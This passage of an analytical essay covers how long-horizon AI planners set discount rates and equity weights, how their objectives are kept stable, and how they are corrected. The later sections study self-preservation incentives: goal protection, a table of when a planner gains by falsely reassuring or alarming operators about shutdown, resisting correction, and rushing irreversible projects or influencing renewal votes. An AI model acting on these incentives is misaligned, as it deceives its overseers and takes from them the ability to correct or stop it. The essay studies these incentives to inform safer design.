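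The provisions on people leave similar gaps. Models should not favour anyone because of a protected trait and should limit disruption to people other than the user, but neither rule specifies how much more a dollar matters to a poor household than to a rich one. On most moral questions, models should set out the main views without taking a side. This suits a conversation about discounting but does not give a planner a discount rate to use.

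The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's own ethical judgement. In it, Anthropic expresses particular concern about catastrophes that would damage the world's long-term prospects, so it bears on future people. It also tells Claude to consider how severe, widespread and reversible a harm would be, and lists fairness and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values to weigh. But it sets no discount rate or equity weights, so two versions of Claude could both follow it sincerely and recommend different flood plans.

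Outsiders can criticise these documents but have no vote on them. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec and the public can send comments, but a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Anthropic asks outside experts and its own models for their views and allows Claude to refuse tasks it finds wrong, but the company makes the final decisions. The main revisions announced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* between September 2025 and August 2026 concerned agents, mental health, teenagers and false premises, not how much weight to give future people.

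Published rules make it possible to test whether a model follows them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can catch a model breaking a rule, but they would not detect a discount rate that no rule mentions, so they cannot replace measuring the trade-offs directly.

### Asking the public

Developers can also ask the public to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They trained one model on the principles that won broad support and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own. The resulting paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), reports that the publicly guided model showed less social bias and did about as well on language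 and mathematics.

To choose the principles, the organisers looked for statements with support across different groups of voters. The groups disagreed about a proposal to put the needs of marginalised communities first and another to put individual liberty above collective welfare, so both were left out. Looking for consensus is a sensible way to write rules that most people can live with, but it exposes disputed value choices poorly, because the final text omits the dispute while the model still has to balance the competing values somehow.

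OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later trial with more than 1,000 people from around the world. OpenAI compared their views on model behaviour with its Spec, found that the two largely agreed, and changed some rules where they differed. Many consultations never lead to such changes. OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on.

Either method could deal with time and distribution if the organisers asked about them directly. They could show participants two flood plans, one cheaper now and one that protects more people in 2120, and explain how each would affect rich and poor districts. Few participants would think to propose a value for η, but many could say which plan they preferred and why.

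### A simulated citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss a question before making recommendations. Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a model the preferences of such an assembly without convening one. They drew profiles of citizens from US census data and used a language model to simulate the choices that people with those profiles would make. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to reproduce the spread of those simulated choices.

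The model agreed with the simulated majority in 73.2% of test comparisons before training and 90.6% afterwards, so about two thirds of the disagreements disappeared. On open questions, the model picked its own highest-ranked outcome slightly less often, with the share falling from 36.6% to 30.0% of answers. Its political preferences also became visibly less one-sided, which suggests that the training affected more than the questions it used.

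The citizens, however, were simulated. The higher score shows that one model can learn to imitate another model's predictions about Americans, but not that Americans hold those views or would keep them after hearing evidence and arguing with each other. If the simulating model underrates how much poor people care about a policy, the retrained model learns the same mistake, which then appears to have the authority of an assembly. Asking real people a sample of the same questions would be an obvious check.

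A model's agreement with a majority also reveals little about the exchange rates it uses. Suppose the assembly counts everyone's life equally, while a model counts one life in a favoured country as much as three elsewhere. The two will agree on every choice between one favoured life and four or more others, and on every choice where the favoured lives outnumber the others. A test made up only of such cases would show 100% agreement and miss the threefold bias.

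The method is better at changing a model's preferences than at revealing them. But it produces a useful record, because anyone who sees the target answers can object to them. With a real assembly, the participants could object too.

### Weighting moral theories by credence

Consultation will not end the disagreement, and a planner still has to act. One proposal is to treat moral disagreement like uncertainty about facts. The designer gives each ethical theory a credence, meaning a probability that it is correct, and the planner chooses the action A with the highest value of

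Σₖ pₖ · Vₖ(A)

where pₖ is the credence in theory k and Vₖ(A) is the value of the action according to that theory. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). It makes the designer's doubts explicit, and a critic can dispute the credences one by one.

Theories are difficult to combine because they do not share a common scale. In the earlier century-long case, spending 1 unit now prevents a loss of 20. Pure time preference is zero, and growth of 2% a year makes people in a century about 7.2 times richer. A designer who gives equal credence to η = 1 and η = 2 can add the two verdicts together only by assuming that something is worth the same under both theories.

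| What is worth the same under both | Net value of spending, η = 1 | Net value of spending, η = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for a person today | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| One unit for a person in a century | 12.8 | −32.5 | −9.9 |

The planner spends the unit if its credence in η = 1 is above 26% when the scales are matched today, or above 72% when they are matched a century from now. Nothing in either theory determines which match is right. Weitzman and Gollier ran into the same problem when Weitzman averaged present values and Gollier averaged future values.

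MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt have suggested rescaling the theories so that each one's values vary equally across the available options. When there are only two options, the one favored by theories with more total credence wins, and equal credences produce a tie. This rule treats the theories alike, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change how much the values vary, and so change the decision between the original options.

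Following only the theory with the highest credence avoids comparing the theories' scales, but it makes the result depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. Someone with 40% credence in η = 2 and 60% spread over several values between 1 and 1.4 would follow η = 2 and refuse to spend, although most of their credence supports spending.

A theory on which the stakes are enormous can also dominate the sum. A harm of 1 unit of wellbeing a year for 100,000 years counts as 100,000 units at δ = 0 and about 67 at δ = 1.5%. If a planner has only 1% credence in δ = 0 and 99% in δ = 1.5%, the δ = 0 theory still contributes 94% of the total. Some people will see this as proper caution about the distant future, others as letting an unlikely view determine the plan.

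### Policies that several value settings support

A planner can sometimes avoid choosing between views by looking for actions that every serious view recommends. In GIVE, the average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide ranges from $80 at a discount rate of 3% to $308 at 1.5%. A measure that avoids a ton for $60 is worth its cost at all four of the rates that Rennert and colleagues used, so people who disagree about discounting can all support it. A measure that costs $150 per ton is worth it only at the two lowest rates.

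This is a good way to find a starting point, and it shows people which disputes they can leave open. It becomes less neutral if the planner may act only when all views agree, because the view that puts the least weight on later damage is then enough to block the $150 measure. If the planner instead needed full agreement before allowing a ton of emissions, the view that puts the most weight on later damage would determine the outcome, and the planner would pay up to $308 to avoid that ton. The rule for handling disagreement is therefore also a value choice.

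Another rule is to pick the action whose worst possible mistake is smallest. In the century-long case, that rule favours spending if the theories' scales match today (a worst mistake of 0.6 for spending against 1.8 for not spending) and not spending if they match in a century (32.5 for spending against 12.8 for not spending). The rule has the same problem of scale because the planner must compare the sizes of mistakes under different theories.

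OpenAI's Spec includes a modest form of this approach. If a user's preferred trade-off remains unclear, the model should make assumptions that would be acceptable across plausible scenarios. For a flood plan, it could recommend the measures that pass at every reasonable discount rate and separately list those that pass only at some rates, which would give the official more information than a single optimum.

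### Experts as map-makers

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a similar role for experts in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). Edenhofer had co-chaired the group that wrote the 2014 report on cutting emissions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In their model, experts map possible policy paths, including the goals, means, side effects and underlying values of each, and the public and its representatives choose among them.

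They reject the simpler idea that politicians set goals and experts then find the cheapest way to reach them. Learning about the means can change people's minds about the goal. A voter who supports a strict temperature limit may reconsider after learning that one path to it requires vast plantations on land that now grows food. Others may keep the limit and look for a different path. After people try a policy, experts use the results to redraw the map.

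A map of alternative pathways suits a long-horizon planner better than a single optimum because it shows values and consequences together. But the people who make the map have to leave most things out. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the IPCC, argue that its pathways help shape the future they appear only to describe. Many of the pathways to 2°C relied on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, and including this technology made it look like a normal option even though it hardly existed at the scale required.

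The people who choose a policy can also interfere with the information meant to guide that choice. When governments approved the summary of the 2014 report line by line, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which were directly relevant to who should pay. The full report kept the material, but far fewer people read it.

An AI planner could generate many more paths than a committee can, and check more of their side effects. It would still have to choose perhaps five out of millions to show people. The rule for choosing them needs as much scrutiny as the objective, because people cannot vote for a path they were not shown.

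### Who can object for people not yet born

None of these methods can gather the views of the people who will live with a century-long plan, so someone alive now has to speak for them. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies consider long-term effects and makes recommendations. A public body that does not follow a recommendation must publicly explain why, but the commissioner cannot stop it. An AI developer could give a similar office access to a planner's settings and the right to a written answer to its recommendations.

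Courts can do more, usually in cases brought by people who are already alive. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that part of its climate law was unconstitutional because it pushed too much of the burden of cutting emissions beyond 2030, threatening the freedom of young people who had brought the case. The court also recognised a general duty to protect future generations, but held that people not yet born have no individual rights to enforce. Young plaintiffs are therefore a fair substitute for people harmed in 2050 but a weaker one for people harmed in 2200.

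Living people can also try to take the point of view of people in the future. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to discuss local policy as if they lived in 2060, while others spoke as themselves. The groups speaking for 2060 were more willing to choose demanding projects with later benefits. This suggests that the δ people express in a meeting depends partly on the role they have been given. It doesn't show that the residents of 2060 will want those projects.

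A developer could easily ask a language model to play the residents of 2126 instead. The objection to the simulated assembly is stronger here, because the real residents don't exist yet and the model's answers can't be compared with theirs. A human advocate is also guessing, but the public can question and replace that person.

It is hard to say how much influence an advocate for future people needs. One seat on a committee of ten would give everyone yet to be born a tenth of the votes, while seats in proportion to population would let the unborn outvote the living on everything. Choosing between these rules reopens the old dispute about impartiality and sacrifice. Letting the advocate demand a run with δ set to zero and publish the result would avoid part of that dispute. The advocate could then show what later people lose under the chosen rate without having any votes.

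### When readers cannot rerun the system

Most of these methods depend on disclosure, but knowing a setting is not enough to contest it. A critic who reads that a planner uses δ = 1.5% may reasonably ask what it would recommend at 0.1%. If only the developer can run the system, the critic cannot find out, and the developer can reply that the setting makes little difference without anyone outside being able to check.

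Open code is of limited help to people who want to test a different objective. Biswas and colleagues released their code, but adding a reward for fairness would mean retraining the agents for every set of weights and every starting point. A university might be able to do this, but not a village threatened by flooding. Outsiders usually have neither the training data nor the computers to retrain a large commercial language model.

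Developers can reduce the problem by publishing each plan's effects year by year and group by group, before any discounting or weighting. A reader could then apply other values of δ and η in a spreadsheet. A separate discounting module, of the kind the National Academies recommended, makes this easy. But the spreadsheet can only rank plans the planner has already produced. If the best plan at δ = 0.1% would start building sea walls in 2030, but the planner searched only at 1.5% and never generated that plan, reweighting will not reveal it.

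Critics therefore need a way to get new runs done. A regulator could require the developer of a public planner to do a fixed number of runs each year at the request of affected groups, and to publish the results even when they are embarrassing. The audit trigger in a Reward Report could give these groups a formal right to ask. People would argue over which requests to accept, and groups with good technical advice would make better use of their runs.

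Some of these runs could be easy to do on planners built on language models. Fish and colleagues found that models followed a stated interest rate in at least 94% of choices, so an outsider with ordinary access could request the same plan at several rates and compare the answers. Those choices were simple ones between two sums of money, however. With a long plan, the outsider would also have to check that the model had applied the stated rate throughout and not just repeated it in the introduction.

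## Keeping a chosen objective stable while leaving it open to revision

People who persuade a developer to change a planner's discount rate will also want to stop the next developer from changing it back. A stable objective could mean that the planner keeps to its plans, that updates do not change its values unnoticed, or that nobody can rewrite the objective without due process. A system can have one kind of stability without the others. For example, a planner with its discount factor γ fixed at 0.99 has no reason to reverse its plans, but a programmer can easily change γ.

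### Why plans reverse

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan today will still want to follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. Generally they will not, because the delay before each outcome has shortened, and this changes how much weight they give the outcomes relative to one another.

Suppose a planner divides each value by 1 plus the delay in years, and can have either 100 units in year 10 or 150 units in year 12.

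| Viewed from | 100 units in year 10 | 150 units in year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Year 7 | 25 | 25 |
| Year 10 | 100 | 50 |

The plan is to wait for the 150 units, but in year 10 the planner takes the 100, even though it has received no new information in the meantime.

Strotz proved that when weights depend on delay, a planner avoids such reversals only if it discounts by the same percentage for every year. The planner's choice between two dates depends on the ratio of their weights. Here year 12 has 85% of the weight of year 10 when viewed from today, but only 33% from year 10. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, year 12 would have 98% of the weight of year 10 from either viewpoint.

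Someone who foresees a reversal can bind themselves in advance, which Strotz calls precommitment. The planner in the example would give up to 2.4 units of present value to guarantee that it waits. Alternatively, it can accept that it will take the 100 and choose the best plan it will actually follow. Precommitment is easy to build into software, but Strotz thought people use it sparingly because the future is uncertain and they want to keep their options open. A planner working over a century has even more reason to keep its options open.

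### Tying a schedule to calendar dates

Strotz also distinguished discounting by delay from discounting by date. He might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is his birthday. The weight changes as the day approaches only if nearness is the reason.

A declining discount schedule can be consistent over time if its rates are tied to calendar dates. For example, a schedule might use a rate of 3.5% for 30 years and 3% after that, like the first two steps of the British schedule. In 2026, a planner using it compares 100 units in 2066 with 138 units in 2076. Both dates fall in the 3% period, so the 138 units are worth 102.7 units in 2066, and the planner plans to wait for them. If the 3% rate is tied to the years after 2056, the planner makes the same choice in 2066. If the schedule restarts each year, the planner in 2066 discounts the next ten years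 at 3.5%, values the 138 units at 97.8 and takes the 100.

The same distinction matters when the rate declines because of an uncertain risk, as in Sozou's explanation of hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the weights in the first example are the planner's estimated chances that the world will last until each date. If the world reaches year 10, the planner has learned that the yearly risk is probably low. It should therefore still weight year 12 at 85% of year 10, which makes the 150 units worth 127 and removes the reversal. A planner that restarts the curve ignores this evidence.

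Fixed dates also bring back a mild form of first-period dictatorship. Under a schedule that starts in 2026, people in 2060 must discount their next decade at 3%, although people in 2026 discounted theirs at 3.5%. If the planner gradually gave old preferences less weight, they would constrain later people less, but the planner could then reverse some earlier choices. A constant δ, with risks and growth forecast separately, avoids both problems when everyone accepts the same δ.

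### Why a planner might protect its goals

A planner that keeps to its own plans may also act to stop people from changing its objective. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A planner can have a reason to do this without feeling fear or pride, because it uses its present objective to judge the consequences of being given a new one.

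In the century-long case, a planner with a discount rate of 1.5% values the prevented loss at 4.5 units and spends the 1 unit needed. If its developers raised the rate to 7% before it acted, it would not spend the unit, and by its original objective it would lose 3.5 units. A planner that starts at 7% would lose 0.98 units by its original objective if the developers lowered the rate to 1.5%. Each planner therefore has a reason to prevent the change to its rate, whichever rate is right.

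An agent may still accept a change to its goals when the change serves the goals it already has. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might add to its utility function a commitment to retaliate, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and show this to rivals to deter them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that a system might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment.

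*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analysed agents that can rewrite themselves at any step and showed that whether they protect their goals depends on how they evaluate their future.

| How the agent evaluates the future | Result |
|---|---|
| With whatever utility function it will have by then | It gives itself a function that awards every outcome the top score |
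| With its present function, but ignoring how a rewrite would change its later actions | It is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so harmfully by accident |
| With its present function, taking those later actions into account | It makes only changes that are harmless by its present function |

For example, a chess program might discover a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. An agent of the first type would use the command and would then have no need to win games. An agent of the last type would foresee that using the command would make it play worse, so it would leave the command alone.

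The theorems assume that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite does, and they cover only changes the agent makes itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that the goal-preserving agent would also resist designers trying to correct a mistake. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns people's values, it will have an incentive to stop learning. A planner that learns how much people care about later generations could therefore have an incentive to freeze its first estimate.

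*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes that an agent will not choose to modify its discounting. That conclusion seems to require the consistency Strotz described. For example, the planner that divides by 1 plus the delay would gain 2.4 units today by rewriting its later discounting so that it waits for the 150. Removing reversals from a planner's objective removes this reason for it to change itself, but not its reason to resist correction.

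### Building planners that accept correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. They studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. Its objective should make it shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent or cause a press, and ensure that any systems it builds also obey. While the button is unpressed, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

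Whether a planner has reason to manipulate its operators depends largely on the value its objective gives to shutting down. Suppose continuing is worth 10 units and there is a 50% chance that the operators will press the shutdown button. The planner can falsely reassure them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either trick reduces the value of continuing to 9.

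| Value of shutting down | Act normally | Reassure falsely | Alarm the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Making shutdown exactly as valuable as continuing removes the incentive for either trick. But a planner that is indifferent to shutdown also has no incentive to repair a broken shutdown button. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

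They also rejected two simpler remedies. A penalty for deception leaves the reason to deceive in place, so the agent may look for a method that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal is not enough either. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might readily learn which drugs satisfy them most, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Similarly, a planner could accept new survey evidence about η but resist a correction to how it interprets surveys.

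More recent proposals are more promising. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one, under which the system accepts updates. The system predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, and pursues that predicted reward one step at a time. Because the prediction assumes that no update will happen, the system gains nothing by preventing one. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models given it as a prompt. A long-horizon planner built this way might still start projects that make sense only if its objective never changes.

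*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps safety goals separate from performance and gives them priority. It proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation if the system's learning and planning errors are small. A developer would have to show that these errors are small over the decades a plan covers.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how current language models rate changes to their own values. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which its preference had reversed, and measured how highly the model rated that future. In larger models, the stronger the original preference, the lower the model tended to rate its reversal. The researchers say this does not show that present-day models actively resist changes. The result also comes from forced choices, a kind of test that failed to predict how hard a model would work for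 an outcome in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments.

### Drift between versions

A model's values can also change during an ordinary update that it doesn't resist. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 disputed topics at intervals during training. When they trained a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of the training. When they used machine-written tasks instead, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

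Later training on people's preferences generally had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. But on climate change, two of the three training methods raised supportive answers by 20 and 27 points. A developer who changes the training data to improve a model's writing could therefore also change its stance on policy.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately caused such changes by training two small open models on medical advice and varying the share that was harmful. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. A single score across all the tests would have missed the change.

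One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A developer who tested a planner only with reasoning on could miss a change that appeared when an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

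Kaplan's method also compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how much difference arises by chance. Developers could use the same check on a planner's trade-offs over time, but they would need questions about long delays. If δ rises from 0.5% to 1%, wellbeing a century away falls from 61% to 37% of full weight, but the answer to a question about delaying $100 by one year changes by only about 50 cents.

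Users of a commercial model may not know when it has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests run under the same model name, ChatGPT-5, in August and October 2025. In August, the model showed about ten bad behaviours, such as flattery, for every good one, such as disagreeing with the user. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both, so a difference in testing is a less likely explanation.

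The evidence in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) is weaker. GPT-4o showed a clear effect in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero effect in eight runs in June, even though the model name refers to a fixed version. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, but a fault in the test might also explain eight results of exactly zero.

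Models may become more uniform over many releases. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models a large survey of values and found that successive GPT, Qwen and Llama releases moved towards tighter clusters. But more uniform answers could be further from the values a developer chose. A public planner needs a record of every change to the model, its instructions and its reasoning setting, with test results from before and after, since any such change can alter its trade-offs.

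### Permanent values and constant rewriting

A planner that accepts correction gives power to whoever is allowed to correct it. Strotz imagined brothers who share an estate. The eldest controls it but will die within the year, and then the next brother takes over. The eldest may put the money in an unbreakable trust, or spend heavily on his favourites while he can. A government that expects to lose office has similar options with a public planner.

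In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years. Digital copies need not decay, and they can be checked against each other for errors. William MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that locking in values this way could preserve moral mistakes. If a powerful state had locked in its values in 1700, those values might have given no weight to enslaved people, and no later argument could have changed them.

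Frequently rewriting the objective also does harm, as the American reversals over carbon prices suggest. Suppose a sea wall costs 4 units in each of three terms of government and is useless until finished. If the objective is certain to last, the wall is worth building for any benefit above 12 units. If the wall has a 50% chance of being cancelled at each of the two changes of term, the chance of finishing it is 25% and the expected cost is 7 units, so the benefit must exceed 28 units. A planner that expects this instability will favour quick projects even if δ is zero.

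Permanent lock-in is the worse danger because people can recover from a wasted decade. Making revision too easy can also lead to lock-in, since a group that wins power once could rewrite the objective and then abolish the procedure for changing it again. The revision procedure therefore needs stronger protection than any particular value of δ or η.

### Review dates, supermajorities and expiry

Scheduled review is the easiest rule to defend. Factual updates could follow a fixed schedule, like Britain's five-yearly reviews, without reopening the value parameters δ and η each time. If each update reopened them, a government could present a change in values as a routine factual update.

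Changes to value settings could also take effect after a delay. Strotz was willing to let people bind their future choices if the commitment began a couple of years later, because he worried mainly about decisions that bring an immediate gain but a later loss. In the first example, anyone who decides before year 7 chooses the 150 units. Similarly, a government that could change δ only from the next term onwards would have less to gain from favouring its own years in office. Operators would still need to be able to pause a planner that was causing harm. Pausing should be easier than rewriting the settings, though a pause can also do harm, for example by leaving a sea wall half built.

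A supermajority rule, such as a requirement for two thirds of the votes, prevents reversals when support moves between 45% and 55%. It can still allow the objective to change. Germany's constitution requires two thirds of both houses for an amendment, and parliament has amended it more than 60 times since 1949. However, the rule also protects the initial objective, even if nobody chose it. If a developer left γ at 0.99 by default, just over a third of the legislature could keep it there. The first objective should therefore need the same level of support as later changes, and a temporary one should apply until it gets that support.

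An expiry date puts the burden of renewing an objective on those who want to keep it. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, by which time most of the adults who had made it would be dead. James Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, and that regular expiry would make rights and property insecure. It could make a planner's projects insecure too. If the planner had to stop when its objective expired, a minority that opposed the whole plan could end it by blocking renewal.

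Expiry also gives a planner a reason to act early. If its objective counts outcomes after the expiry date and it expects a less favourable objective to replace it, the planner may rush into irreversible projects or try to influence the vote on renewal. A safer rule would require a new vote but, if that vote failed, keep existing projects running on the old objective for a limited time. During that time, the planner would need separate approval for anything its successor could not undo.
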